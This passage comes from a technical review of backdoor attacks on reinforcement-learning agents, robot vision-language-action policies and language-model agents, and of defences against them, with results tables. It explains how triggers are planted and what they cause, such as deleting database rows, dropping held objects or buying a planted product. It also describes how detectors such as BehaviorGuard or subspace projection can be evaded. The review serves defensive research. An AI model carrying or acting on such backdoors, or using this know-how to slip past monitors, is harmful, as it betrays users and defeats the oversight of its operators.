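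Their own attack waits until an episode is over and then adjusts the rewards, so that the later consequences of obeying the trigger cancel out. Write V(s) for the return that a policy π can expect from state s in the original task, V′(s) for the same quantity in the altered task, and a⁺ for the target action. The paper proves two equalities that hold for every policy:

- in a triggered state, V′(s) = π(a⁺ | s), the probability that the policy takes the target action;
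- in an ordinary state, V′(s) = V(s).

The first equality implies that the best policy in a triggered state always takes the target action, whatever follows. The second implies that the best policy in every other state is the one an honest trainer would want. An agent that learns the altered task perfectly therefore has a perfect backdoor and loses no skill. The proof assumes that the trigger never occurs naturally and that the attacker knows the exact values. In practice, the attacker has to estimate those values from finished episodes, and training doesn't always find the best policy.

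In experiments, the attack succeeded 100% of the time in all six environments, which included car racing, merging onto a highway and trading bitcoin, and the agents kept at least 96.5% of a clean agent's return. In the trading task, the attacker ended up poisoning only 0.0006% of the training data. A version of TrojDRL that did not alter the agent's actions succeeded 99.8% of the time in Breakout but only 57.2% in highway merging. Atari games, which supplied much of the early evidence, seem to have been easy targets.

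SleeperNets can require very large changes to the rewards, and Rathbun and colleagues suggest that a victim could scan the rewards for outliers. Like activation clustering, this would help a company if an intruder had entered its training system, but it would not help a buyer of the trained agent.

Ma and colleagues tested fixed bonuses more widely, on 38 backdoor designs in six tasks, and found no value that worked for all of them. Raising the bonus made the backdoor more reliable but the agent worse at its task. Their attack, UNIDOOR, monitors backdoor reliability and task performance during training and adjusts the bonus accordingly. They evaluated it on 11 tasks, 53 backdoor designs and three learning algorithms. They also argue that SleeperNets still depends on expert tuning for each task, although Rathbun and colleagues describe it as universal.

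When actions are continuous, such as the force on a robot's joint, an agent exploring on its own rarely takes the target action and so rarely earns the bonus. UNIDOOR therefore also changes some of the recorded actions. This may help defenders, since Rathbun and colleagues consider altered actions easier to detect than altered observations and rewards.

Some agents can acquire a backdoor without any change to rewards. Dai, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *TrojanTO*, studied agents that learn from recorded runs by predicting the next action, much as a language model predicts the next word. Changing the rewards had almost no effect on these agents. The attack instead modifies a finished model, using poisoned runs equal in number to 0.3% of the dataset. The original developer's training records would therefore be clean, and scanning their rewards would not reveal the backdoor.

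How well such a backdoor works depends on the action it has to produce. In preliminary tests, backdoors almost always made a simulated walker push its joints to the limit, but those meant to produce an action in the middle of the range worked only 11% of the time.

### Searching for the signal before deployment

A defender with a simulator can search for a trigger by acting as the attacker. *PolicyCleanse*, published in 2022, trains a second agent to play against the suspect agent and rewards it when the suspect does badly. If the second agent finds moves that make the suspect fail, the defender treats them as a likely trigger and retrains the suspect on matches that contain them.

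Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *Plan2Cleanse*, do without the second agent and search directly through sequences of opponent moves:

1. Try an opponent move in the simulator, let the suspect agent respond, and continue for several steps.
2. Score the sequence by the reward that the suspect fails to earn. If r_t is the suspect's reward at step t, the score is the discounted sum of −r_t.
3. Pass the best score back to the earlier moves that led to it. Then try a new move, chosen either at random or from the region around the best one so far.
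4. Replay the highest-scoring sequences to check that they reliably cause the failure.

They compared the methods on Run to Goal and on a simulated mobile phone network, where the backdoored agent controls the base stations. Of the three kinds of network agent, one responded to its triggers almost always, one sometimes and one rarely. The table gives the share of search attempts that found at least one working trigger within 1,000 episodes.

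| Backdoored agent | Random search | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (humanoids) | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Run to Goal (ants) | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Phone network, responds almost always | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Phone network, responds sometimes | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Phone network, responds rarely | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

In the ant race, PolicyCleanse did no better than random moves. Chen and colleagues think ants have so little freedom of movement that an opponent can find the trigger by chance. The original PolicyCleanse experiments reached 80% for humanoids, but with 3,000 episodes instead of 1,000.

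A search like this could mistake an ordinary weakness for a backdoor, because a well-trained opponent can also find ways to beat a clean agent. But when Chen and colleagues ran their full procedure on clean agents in every environment, it found no triggers.

Plan2Cleanse can also intervene during a match. When an opponent's move is close to a trigger the search has already found, it simulates several alternative actions a few steps ahead and replaces the agent's action with the best one. Against triggered opponents, this raised the humanoid's win rate from 34.7% to 53.3%, above a clean agent's 47.0%. PolicyCleanse's retraining raised it only to 39.7%, but for the ants it reached 40.3%, compared with 31.3% for Plan2Cleanse. Each correction to a humanoid takes about 2,000 simulated steps, so the method needs a simulator that is both fast and accurate.

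Both searches work without a description of the trigger or its duration, but they require a definition of failure, which in these games is lost reward. The office agent that leaks a customer's record and still delivers a correct summary would lose no reward if its score depended only on the summary. Chen and colleagues point out that a defender can write other rules, such as "the humanoid falls over", but this means listing the possible harms in advance.

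A search can also miss a rare trigger, and an attacker who knows the method can design a backdoor that evades it. The PolicyCleanse paper acknowledges this possibility of evasion but argues that such a backdoor would be less effective and easier to notice.

### Removing the trigger from each observation

*Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a defence meant to clean the agent's input without finding the trigger. The defender collects observations from a clean environment and finds the directions in which they vary most, which span a "safe subspace". During a run, the defence projects every new observation s onto this subspace and gives the agent only the result, Ps.

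If the trigger adds a pattern δ that lies entirely outside the subspace, then Pδ = 0 and

P(s + δ) = Ps + Pδ = Ps.

The agent receives the same input with or without the trigger, so the backdoor can't activate. The defence needs no retraining and processes each observation separately. Its guarantee depends on the assumption that Pδ = 0.

Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, tested that assumption in Breakout. With about 32,000 clean samples and a subspace of 20,000 dimensions, the defence neutralised a white patch in the corner, where clean frames never change. They then used a missing brick as the trigger. The game's rules never produce that gap, but bricks often vanish in normal play, so the pattern lies inside the safe subspace. The projection left it in place, and the agent's score did not recover. The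 defence also took several days to run, longer than training the agent had taken.

Two other teams tried the defence on TrojDRL's patches, and both got similar Breakout scores with and without the trigger, as the equation predicts. Their results differ on how much the defence lowers scores in normal play. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the defended agent scored 21.5, compared with 22.9 for an undefended agent without the trigger. In Yu and colleagues' tests, which used a different scoring scale, the defence cut the normal score from 445 to 212. The choice of subspace may be one reason for the difference, since a subspace that is too small loses details that the agent needs.

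*ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) applies the same idea to agents that manage mobile networks. It recovered full performance with as few as eight clean observations, but only for triggers that the experimenters confined to directions outside the safe subspace. The idea seems poorly suited to BackdooRL because its signal is unusual only as a sequence.

### Reading the agent's neurons

Vyas and colleagues then looked for the trigger in the agent's activations. They used a small grid world in which the agent has to reach a goal without stepping on lava. The lava squares are in different places in each episode, and the trigger is a cross-shaped arrangement of them. The backdoored agent walks into the lava when it sees the cross. In 1,000 episodes without the trigger, this agent and a clean one both succeeded about 95% of the time.

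The detector learns only from clean episodes. It records the activations of 64 neurons across 10,000 of these episodes and sets a normal range for each neuron, for instance between its 2nd and 98th percentiles. It flags a new episode if too many activations fall outside these ranges. The best version caught 92% of episodes with the trigger and flagged 3% of those without it. The paper gives the detector's highest AUROC as 0.96 in one place and 0.98 in another.

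This supports the argument that a hidden trigger must show up somewhere in the activations, even when it blends into the scene. The reported accuracy is probably higher than a real defender would get, though. Vyas and colleagues tried nine detectors at 80 thresholds each and picked the best using episodes with known triggers, which a real defender would not have. They also tested only one backdoored agent in this world. The detector classifies whole episodes but ignores the order of events, so it would miss a trigger that differs from normal play only in that order, unless the agent's memory of the order changes the activations.

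### BehaviorGuard: watching for sustained changes

Yu and colleagues monitor what the agent is about to do instead of its neurons. BehaviorGuard first records how often the policy favours each action in harmless runs. If μ_k and σ_k are the average and the standard deviation of the probability of action k, the drift score at step t is

D_t = ½ Σ_k ((p_{t,k} − μ_k) / σ_k)²,

where p_{t,k} is the current probability of action k. Suppose the probability of moving left is normally 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.05. If it jumps to 0.95, this action alone adds 98 to the score.

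BehaviorGuard evaluates a run by its average score and its share of rare scores, because one high score could come from an unusual but legitimate situation. A separate mechanism acts during the run. After five suspicious steps in a row, it has a 50% chance at each step of replacing the agent's action with the one that was most common at that point in harmless runs.

The drift score alone did poorly against BackdooRL. A backdoored player follows a fixed routine, so its runs can look unusually regular compared with those of a normal player, whose behavior varies a lot in response to its opponent. Yu and colleagues added a measure of how abruptly the distribution of scores changes from one step to the next. The table shows the share of triggered matches that each version caught while flagging 1% of harmless matches.

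| Game | Drift score alone | With change from step to step |
|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | 52% | 92% |
| Sumo | 45% | 88% |
| Run to Goal (ants) | 50% | 90% |

Both versions start from the same scores, but the better one also uses their order, which is some of the clearest evidence in these experiments for judging steps together. With the corrections on, the triggered agent's win rate in You Shall Not Pass rose from 18.3% to 47.8%, close to its normal 48.7%. The whole process took 35 minutes in a test on Atari games, compared with 2.2 hours for the subspace defence.

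Some details are hard to interpret. The formula assumes a list of separate actions, but the bodies in BackdooRL move with continuous forces, and the paper leaves continuous actions to future work. The replacement action depends on the step number, not on where the ball or the opponent is. Surprisingly, these replacements restored a triggered Breakout agent to a score of 518, above the 445 of normal play, although scores varied widely between episodes.

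| Defence | What it judges | What it assumes about the trigger | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyCleanse | Sequences of opponent moves | An opponent's moves activate it, and the agent's return falls | A simulator, and the weights for retraining |
| Plan2Cleanse | Sequences before deployment, single moves during a match | It causes lost reward or breaks a stated rule | A simulator |
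| Subspace defence | Single observations | It lies outside the normal range of variation | Clean observations |
| Activation detector | A whole episode, ignoring order | It causes unusual activations | Clean episodes and access to the neurons |
| BehaviorGuard | Each step, then several together | It changes the agent's choices for several steps | Records of harmless runs and the action probabilities |

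BehaviorGuard waits for a fifth suspicious step before it responds, which suits BackdooRL because its victims take dozens of steps to lose. The wait would be a weakness against an action-level backdoor that needs only one action, such as a sharp turn into traffic, because the harm would already be done. Yu and colleagues also warn that the defender may have to collect new records whenever the opponents or the policy change. They have not yet tested BehaviorGuard against an attacker who trains the backdoor to keep the drift score low.

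## Robot policies that change behaviour when they see a trigger

A robot arm has no short list of actions for a detector like BehaviorGuard to track, and an unfamiliar task can make its normal movements look suspicious.

Many robots now run on vision-language-action policies, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce motor commands. *AttackVLA* (2025) divides these policies into three parts: a vision encoder that turns images into numerical representations, a large language model that combines them with the instruction, and an action tokenizer that converts the model's output into movements. OpenVLA, an open policy that many of these experiments use, divides each movement into 256 possible values and predicts them much as a language model predicts the next word.

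A command for one arm has seven numbers:

a = (Δx, Δy, Δz, Δr_x, Δr_y, Δr_z, g)

The first three numbers in each command change the hand's position, the next three rotate it, and g opens or closes the gripper. At query q, the policy receives an observation o_q and an instruction u, and returns a short chunk of commands, A_q = π(o_q, u). The robot carries out the chunk, the cameras record the new scene, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. Xu, Shang and colleagues point out in *SilentDrift* that the robot doesn't look again until it has finished a chunk. Each command is relative to the last position, so small errors add up in the meantime.

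### A failed task, a different goal or a dropped object

The attack in *BadVLA* (2025) makes the robot fail at whatever task it is doing. It changes the vision encoder so that an image with the trigger gets a very different representation from the same image without it. The similarity between the two representations, where 1 means they point in the same direction, fell from 0.98 to 0.21. The rest of the policy has learned only from normal representations, so it responds to the triggered ones with incoherent movements. On LIBERO, a standard set of simulated household tasks, the backdoored OpenVLA policies succeeded in at least 93% of runs without the trigger and at most 5% with it. The arm starts along its normal path and gradually drifts away, so the first few movements may look fine.

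*Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects* (Zhou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) presents GoBA, an attack that gives a robot a different goal when a particular object is in the scene. A robot told to put a can of soup in a basket instead picks up the trigger object and sets it down elsewhere. It reaches, grips and carries as it would in a legitimate task.

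Zhou and colleagues scored each triggered run by whether the robot touched nothing, attempted the attacker's goal or completed it. The π0 policy completed the attacker's goal in 97.0% of triggered runs, and OpenVLA did so in 58.4%. OpenVLA failed at the user's task in about 99% of triggered runs, and in many of those it did not complete the attacker's goal either. Attempts failed more often when objects were hard to grasp. Without the trigger, both policies performed about as well as policies without a backdoor.

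In *DropVLA*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) targeted a single low-level action, opening the gripper while the robot is holding something. In simulation, a visual trigger made the gripper open within 0.05 seconds in at least 98.7% of triggered runs. On a real arm, the attack worked in only 20% of 200 trials. Xu and colleagues link the lower success rate to the moving camera, which shifts the trigger's position in the image. In simulation, too, the attack became less reliable when the trigger appeared in an unfamiliar position.

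In UNIDOOR's terms, GoBA is a policy-level backdoor and DropVLA is an action-level one. BadVLA is neither, because it has no target action or strategy. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) calls this kind of attack untargeted deviation.

### TMT: checking each query from inside the policy

The detector in *TMT* runs alongside the policy and checks every query. It needs harmless runs and access to the policy's internal representations, but no training data, description of the trigger or clean copy of the policy. Researchers could therefore also try it on backdoors like the one in *FlipVLA* (2026), which an attacker plants by changing individual bits of the stored weights.

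The policy first turns the images and instruction into tokens, each a list of numbers representing a small piece of the input. It then passes the tokens through a series of layers that each change them. TMT has one branch for the input tokens and another for the changes between layers.

**Input branch.** Let X be the N input tokens, with d numbers each, and c the average of the tokens from the previous query. During training, a network f sees harmless tokens mixed with random noise and learns to predict the noise minus the tokens. The noise averages zero, so when the input contains no noise, the best prediction is simply −X. The score is the squared error of that prediction:

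s = ‖X + f(X, c)‖² / (Nd)

A network that has learned only from harmless queries should make larger errors on unusual ones.

**Transition branch.** Let H_ℓ be the tokens at layer ℓ. A second network learns to predict the change to the next layer,

Δ_ℓ = (H_{ℓ+1} − H_ℓ) / σ_ℓ,

where σ_ℓ corrects for some layers making larger changes than others. The score is the average squared error on the tokens with the worst predictions. A new task also changes the tokens, but if the policy processes it in much the same way as familiar ones, the network can still predict the change. The bet is that a backdoor disrupts this relationship between layers.

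TMT raises an alarm when either score exceeds its threshold. Like E-valuator, it sets its thresholds using the highest scores in whole harmless runs.

During deployment, the transition branch monitors only one pair of adjacent layers. To choose the pair, TMT waits for the input branch to flag a run on a familiar task, checks that the changes between layers are also abnormal, and selects the pair with the largest deviation. Nobody has to label the run as malicious, but TMT can't choose the pair until such a run occurs. The results on unfamiliar tasks therefore assume that the monitor has already encountered the backdoor once on a familiar task. If the trigger first appears on an unfamiliar task, the defender may not know which pair to monitor.

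### Results on unfamiliar tasks

The main test used a backdoored version of OpenVLA and the ten long tasks in LIBERO-10. The experimenters fitted each detector on harmless runs of three tasks and tested it on the others. Each cell in the table shows the share of triggered runs caught, then the share of harmless runs flagged.

| Detector | BadVLA | GoBA | DropVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 22.57% / 0% | 4% / 0% | 0.8% / 2% |
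| TeCo | 0.57% / 7.71% | 5.71% / 0.86% | 6% / 1.6% |
| DeDe | 0.57% / 3.43% | 2% / 6.86% | 0% / 0% |
| DUP-MS | 0% / 0.29% | 4.86% / 0% | 1.6% / 2% |
| TrustVLA | 100% / 0.57% | 18% / 50.86% | 0.4% / 0.4% |
| ReDiffuser | 100% / 4% | 15.14% / 0.29% | 22.8% / 0% |
| FIPER | 0% / 1.71% | 5.14% / 1.14% | 26% / 0% |
| TMT | 100% / 0.57% | 83.43% / 8.57% | 73.6% / 0% |

STRIP, TeCo, DeDe and DUP-MS are adapted from backdoor detectors for image or language models. ReDiffuser and FIPER come from work on unusual robot behaviour and failures. These two can be good at detecting when a robot is failing at a task, but a robot under GoBA's control performs the wrong task competently.

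*TMT* describes the comparison as post hoc. This usually means the experimenters made some analysis choices after the original experiments, so the margin over the other detectors could be smaller in a fresh test. The false-alarm rate for GoBA is also high for practical use, since a robot that did 100 harmless jobs a day would stop about nine times. On two other policies, TMT caught 87.67% and 83.33% of GoBA runs and flagged less than 1% of harmless ones, although the paper calls these results preliminary.

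STRIP, the image-blending check, detected only 4% of triggered GoBA runs with a threshold set on three tasks, although its AUROC was 0.94. When it was fitted on harmless runs of all the tasks, it caught 80.4% of triggered runs and wrongly flagged 3% of harmless ones. Even then, it caught only 30% of BadVLA runs and 22.5% of DropVLA runs. In another test of robot policies, *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026), STRIP missed the backdoors. Repeating the same input exposed them, as did comparing the distribution of actions with normal behaviour.

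TMT has a milder version of the same threshold problem. Its AUROC for DropVLA rounded to 1.000, so a lower threshold could have caught nearly every triggered run with almost no false alarms. But a defender who has seen only harmless runs of other tasks cannot know where to set the threshold.

The DropVLA alarms also came late, on average 5.68 queries after the trigger appeared. With eight commands per chunk, as in Xu and colleagues' experiments, this is a delay of about 45 commands, and the robot would probably have dropped the object by then. Xu and colleagues suggest a separate check on safety-critical actions. Before the gripper opens, for example, the controller could compare the command with the robot's recent positions and the forces on its hand, and delay the command if it doesn't fit them.

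### Why BadVLA is easier to detect

TrustVLA caught every BadVLA run in this comparison but almost no DropVLA runs. In their own tests, reported in *TrustVLA* (2026), Fu, Guo and colleagues detected 1,989 of 2,000 BadVLA runs and flagged none of 2,000 harmless ones. Their detector measures the policy's uncertainty about each token at each layer. This uncertainty normally varies across the image, but BadVLA's trigger makes it nearly uniform.

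These results are probably so good because BadVLA forces the triggered representations away from the normal ones, which is the kind of change an internal detector is designed to detect. GoBA and DropVLA plant their backdoors through extra or altered demonstrations and have no such step. Fu and colleagues developed TrustVLA using BadVLA and INFUSE, an attack whose backdoor survives later fine-tuning, and they limit their claims to visual triggers that occupy a small part of the image. The low scores on GoBA and DropVLA also come from a competing team's adaptation, which may understate how well the method works.

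When TrustVLA raises an alarm, it covers small regions of the image, up to about 6% of the total, until covering one returns the score to normal. It then fills in that region from its surroundings and gives the repaired image to the policy. On a physical robot, BadVLA's trigger cut success to one run in 30 on each of two tasks. With TrustVLA, the robot succeeded in 15 and 24 of 30 runs, compared with 17 and 28 for the same backdoored policy without the trigger.

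### What one step of history contributes

A trajectory-level detector seems well suited to detecting GoBA, since the movements are ordinary and only the goal is wrong. *TMT* argues that telling malicious from harmless behaviour depends on which goal the sequence of actions serves, but its detector never examines the whole sequence. The input branch uses one previous query, and the transition branch uses none.

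| GoBA runs caught | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Input branch alone | 95.4% | 0.57% |
| Transition branch alone | 88.8% | 83.43% |
| Both branches | 95.4% | 83.43% |

On familiar tasks, removing the previous query lowers detection from 95.4% to 89.8% and roughly doubles the average delay before an alarm, from 3.12 to 6.69 queries. But on unfamiliar tasks, the transition branch alone catches as many GoBA runs as both branches together. TMT's success is therefore evidence that access to a policy's internals helps detection, but much weaker evidence that analysing whole trajectories does. BehaviorGuard's results on BackdooRL support trajectory analysis more directly.

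Whole-trajectory analysis might still work well on robots. All the detectors in the comparison produce a score at each query, and none checks whether the whole run serves the user's instruction.

It is also unclear what TMT detects in the GoBA runs. Its alarms came on average 0.28 queries after the trigger appeared, before the robot had done much. The reported rates compare runs with the trigger object to runs without it, so the detector could be responding to an unfamiliar object rather than to the backdoor. Researchers could test this by putting a harmless new object in the scene or by showing the trigger to a policy without a backdoor. Fu and colleagues ran a small test of the first kind on TrustVLA, with 20 runs for each of two harmless patches, and got no alarms.

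### The real-robot trial

The TMT team also tested GoBA on a physical arm with four pick-and-place tasks. In one example, a robot told to put a carrot in a pot picked up a knife instead. The team fitted the detectors on harmless runs of two tasks and tested them on the other two, with 30 runs per task. TMT caught every triggered run and flagged none of the harmless ones. The test included only 60 harmless runs, so the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 5%.

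A much simpler detector, RND, got the same perfect result. It measures only how unfamiliar the robot's physical state is, such as the position of its joints. In simulation, RND caught just 0.57% of GoBA runs on unfamiliar tasks and flagged 37.43% of harmless ones, so the physical trial seems to have been a much easier test. In the physical trial, DUP-MS also caught every triggered run, but it flagged two-thirds of the harmless ones. The team left out STRIP and TeCo because they query the policy several times for each observation, which was too slow for the robot to operate in real time.

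### Repairing the policy

BadVLA's average attack success rate was still between 90.6% and 97.9% after further training on clean data for a new set of tasks. Compressing the images or adding noise to them didn't stop the attack either.

*TMT* proposes a repair called self-distillation, in which the backdoored policy teaches a copy of itself. The defender runs two versions of the same scene, one with the trigger and one without. The original policy, with its weights frozen, sees only the clean scene, and the robot carries out its actions in both. The copy learns to produce those same actions from either view. If o is the clean observation, õ the triggered one and π′ the copy, training minimises

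‖π′(o, u) − π(o, u)‖² + ‖π′(õ, u) − π(o, u)‖².

The first term preserves normal behaviour, and the second teaches the copy to act as if the trigger were absent.

| Attack | Success with trigger, before | Success with trigger, after | Success without trigger, before | Success without trigger, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 0% | 92.2% | 94.0% | 91.8% |
| GoBA | 0.4% | 94.8% | 95.0% | 94.6% |
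| DropVLA | 0% | 95.5% | 94.0% | 94.4% |

These preliminary results come close to full recovery. The method doesn't need a clean policy to copy, which a buyer of a backdoored model seldom has. But it needs paired runs with and without the trigger, so the defender must already know the trigger and be able to reproduce it. A TMT alarm shows that something is wrong at a particular query, but not which object or word caused it. The repair also may not remove a second backdoor with a different trigger.

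TrustVLA avoids this requirement by searching for the trigger in each suspicious image. Bera (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) similarly looks for tokens that attract abnormal attention in the policy's later layers and masks them without retraining the whole model. Both would struggle with the attack in *State Backdoor* (2026), where the trigger is the robot's initial state and the image contains no separate object to remove.

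## Shopping, database and file-handling agents with hidden triggers

A robot policy turns images into movements without any written reasoning, so a detector has little to compare with the user's instruction. Most language-model agents write out a thought before each action. A detector can check these thoughts too, but they also give an attacker more places to hide a change.

### Where the trigger appears and what it changes

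In 2024, two groups examined what a backdoor could do in such an agent. In *BadAgent*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024) built one agent that managed files through a command line, one that navigated websites and one that shopped online. The file agent's trigger was in the request, so the attacker had to be able to give the agent instructions, which the researchers call an active attack. The other two attacks were passive, because the agent came across the trigger in a web page or a shop's product while working for an ordinary user. The backdoor was designed to make the file agent run an untrusted program, the web agent click on the planted part of the page and the shopping agent buy the product.

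The models were small, with 6 to 13 billion parameters. Triggered agents carried out the payload in 85% to 100% of runs, and no agent did so without the trigger. The attack used a lot of poisoned data. The paper says half of the training examples were poisoned, although another of its tables lists some of the same results with a poisoned share of 100%. When the share was 20%, the attack still had a 100% success rate on all three tasks with one fine-tuning method, but only 35% on the file tasks with the other.

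The team also measured what share of the other steps the agent got right. For the file agent, this share was usually lower when the trigger was present. In the worst case it was 36.6%, compared with 61.2% on clean requests, so a user might have noticed that the job had gone badly. After further training on clean examples, the attack still worked at least 90% of the time, even when the defender knew which layers the attacker had changed.

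Yang and colleagues classify these backdoors by where the trigger appears and whether the final answer changes.

| Type | Trigger | Example | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query-Attack | In the user's request | Asked for a type of shoe, the agent searches only one brand | Changed |
| Observation-Attack | In something the environment returns | The agent searches normally but picks that brand whenever it appears in the results | Changed |
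| Thought-Attack | Can be a whole kind of task, such as translation | The agent always calls one particular translation tool | Correct |

The planted behaviour begins at step j + 1, after j normal steps. In a Query-Attack, j can be zero, so the agent's first thought is already wrong. It can also be larger, as when an agent asked to delete one file lists the directory as usual and only then decides to delete everything in it. In an Observation-Attack, j is always at least 1, because the agent has to act before the environment can return anything. A detector that checks only the request and the opening steps would miss the attack.

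In a Thought-Attack, an attacker who controlled the translation tool could copy every document while still giving the user a good translation. As with the office agent's leak, a guard model that read only the answer would have nothing to flag. The tool call would also look normal for a translation task. Even the full trajectory might not reveal the backdoor, because the clearest evidence is that the agent never chooses another tool, a pattern visible only across many runs.

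### Seven attacks on four kinds of agent

In BackdoorAgent, Feng and colleagues tested seven published attacks in one framework. Their four agents answer questions, write code, use websites and drive a simulated car. Two of the attacks target the agent's planning, three target its memory, and two target its tools or surroundings. Each attack alters the output of only one component.

At every step, the framework adds the new plan, retrieved memory and tool result to the model's context and removes nothing. A trigger that enters through a tool result at step 3 is therefore still in the context at step 10, and the agent may have repeated it in its plans since then.

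For GPT-based agents, the paper's headline result is a "trigger persistence" rate of 43.58% when the attack targets planning, 77.97% when it targets memory and 60.28% when it targets tools. These figures are the share of triggered runs in which the planted behaviour occurred, regardless of how many steps after the trigger it came. They do not measure how long a trigger lasted, despite the name. The paper later reports the same values as average attack success rates, and averaging its results for GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini on three of the four agents gives exactly these values.

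| Model family | Planning attacks | Memory attacks | Tool attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 43.6% | 78.0% | 60.3% |
| Claude | 10.4% | 54.8% | 23.1% |
| Gemini | 39.5% | 75.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen | 35.4% | 55.5% | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek | 27.8% | 38.9% | 42.2% |

Memory attacks worked best in four of the five families, but the averages depend on which attacks they include and how much of the memory store is poisoned. The GPT planning figure comes from a single attack, because the team ran the other one, BadAgent, only on open-weight models. The tool figure combines an attack that succeeded 88% of the time with one that succeeded 33% of the time. The memory figure is for an attacker who has poisoned a fifth of the memory store. The rate falls to 53.1% with a tenth poisoned and rises to 97.7% with half poisoned.

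These averages also exclude the website agent. Of the two GPT models, only GPT-4o mini was tested on it, and no attack there succeeded more than 8.9% of the time. Including those results would lower the GPT averages to about 37%, 68% and 52%.

Stronger models were not consistently safer. Under one memory attack, a coding agent on GPT-5.2 showed the planted behaviour in 85.9% of triggered runs. It also completed 88.3% of its tasks, compared with 84.7% without the attack. The attacker in the coding tasks aimed to cause destruction, such as deleting a database, so an operator who only tested the finished code could have rated this agent as one of the better ones. The planning attack succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 1.0% of coding runs, but in 97.4% of runs on websites.

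Feng and colleagues argue that small changes grow in agents that act in a loop, because each action alters the next situation. Their evidence is the driving agent, where the planning attack succeeded at least 92% of the time on five open-weight models, compared with at most 22% in coding and question answering. But the loop can't be the whole explanation, because the same attack succeeded in only 14% to 58% of driving runs on the five closed models.

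### Does a backdoored model sound too certain?

In *ConfGuard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that backdoored language models produce the attacker's text with unusually high confidence, meaning that they assign unusually high probabilities to its tokens (words or parts of words). The researchers attribute this to repetition. If a tenth of 10,000 training examples have the same target text, and training goes through the data three times, the model trains on that text 3,000 times and on each ordinary example three times.

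ConfGuard is a detector that checks each output separately and stops it when the model has given ten consecutive tokens a probability above 99% each. The joint probability of those ten tokens is more than 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, so the model is close to reproducing memorized text.

In tests on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, ConfGuard caught an average of 94.1% to 99.8% of backdoored answers, depending on the model and dataset. It also wrongly flagged 1.4% to 18.6% of ordinary answers. The check added 0.02 seconds to a response that took 5.42 seconds.

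Feng and colleagues looked for a similar signal in their agents and found it weak. Tokens that belonged to the attacker's target had slightly higher probabilities on average, but the gap varied between tasks. They also compared the agent's token probabilities with those of a reference model, which separated clean from backdoored runs only modestly better than chance.

These results do not really conflict, because the tests used different backdoors and measurements. The models in the ConfGuard tests had learned to produce one fixed text, and an output counted as backdoored only if it contained that text in full. In the agents, the attacker's goal could take a different form in each task, and a planted memory can influence a model that has never seen the attacker's text in training. An average over tokens can also hide a short run of high-confidence tokens that ConfGuard's counter would detect.

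ConfGuard might still work on some agents. Its main target text was a command from the BadAgent experiments, although the models produced it in answers to quiz and chat questions, not in tool calls. BadAgent's file agent is therefore promising. The shopping agent is less so, since a click on a product may take fewer than ten tokens. Neither paper tested ConfGuard on agent runs.

False alarms could be a bigger problem in agents, which often copy file names and fill in fixed formats, because a clean model can also assign very high probability to such text. ConfGuard's worst false-alarm rate came from a model that the team suspects was trained on the test data or something like it, which would explain the high probabilities without a backdoor.

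### ReAgent: comparing the request, the thoughts and the actions

*Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* presents ReAgent, a detector that looks for contradictions within a run. Suppose an employee asks a database agent to change a customer's address. The request happens to contain the trigger for a backdoor that deletes rows from the same table.

1. The agent thinks, "I need to change the address in the customer table", and issues the command to do so.
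2. It then issues a second command, which deletes rows.
3. It tells the employee that the address is up to date.

ReAgent compares the agent's thought with its action at every step, so what it can detect depends on the thought that comes with the second command. In an "action-only" backdoor, the thought is harmless, for example "I should check that the address has changed". This thought does not match the command, so ReAgent raises an alarm.

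In a "thought-action" backdoor, the agent generates the thought "I need to delete the related rows" and then deletes them. The step check passes because the thought and the action match. At the end of the run, ReAgent gives the model the list of thoughts without the original request and has it infer the instruction behind them. The model might output "Change the customer's address and delete the related rows." The employee never asked for the deletion, so ReAgent raises an alarm.

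The agent's own model makes both comparisons, even though it has a backdoor. The team also tried standard text-similarity scores, but these separated the cases poorly because the original and reconstructed instructions often differ by only a few words. Having the model explain its verdict also helped, reducing false alarms from 38% to 6% in one test.

The table gives the share of attacks that ReAgent missed, followed by the share of harmless runs it flagged.

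| Agent and backdoor | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database, thought-action | 4% / 8% | 6% / 7% | 10% / 6% |
| Database, action-only | 2% / 10% | 14% / 5% | 33% / 8% |
| Files, thought-action | 24% / 5% | 30% / 4% | 28% / 4% |
| Files, action-only | 44% / 5% | 47% / 6% | 24% / 3% |
| Shopping, thought-action | 12% / 17% | 16% / 24% | 37% / 16% |
| Shopping, action-only | 10% / 12% | 21% / 17% | 48% / 22% |

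The 4% in the top row is the best-known result. The same attack succeeded 98% of the time when the request was rephrased before the agent saw it, and 92% of the time when several responses were sampled and checked for agreement. Rephrasing failed because the triggers were everyday words that expressed what the user wanted, so removing them would have changed the request. A filter for out-of-place words also struggled with these triggers. It ranked a nonsense trigger as the most suspicious word in the sentence but placed the everyday triggers about 21 places lower on average.

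However, the 4% is the share of attacks that ReAgent failed to flag, not the share that did damage. ReAgent reconstructs the instruction only after the run has finished, when the rows are already gone. An alarm at that point can still prompt the operator to restore a backup. The step check could prevent the deletion if the harness waited for its result before executing each command.

Shopping produced the most false alarms. In one example, the user asked for something below $40 and the reconstructed instruction read "within my price range", which the model could treat as a contradiction. The team also acknowledges that ReAgent has trouble when the payload fits the request, as when a user asks for shoes and the agent buys one particular brand. ReAgent can sometimes catch this because the agent's thoughts mention a brand that the user did not, but a check that flags such small additions will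 also flag harmless ones. A Thought-Attack that favours one translation tool would probably be hard to detect for the same reason.

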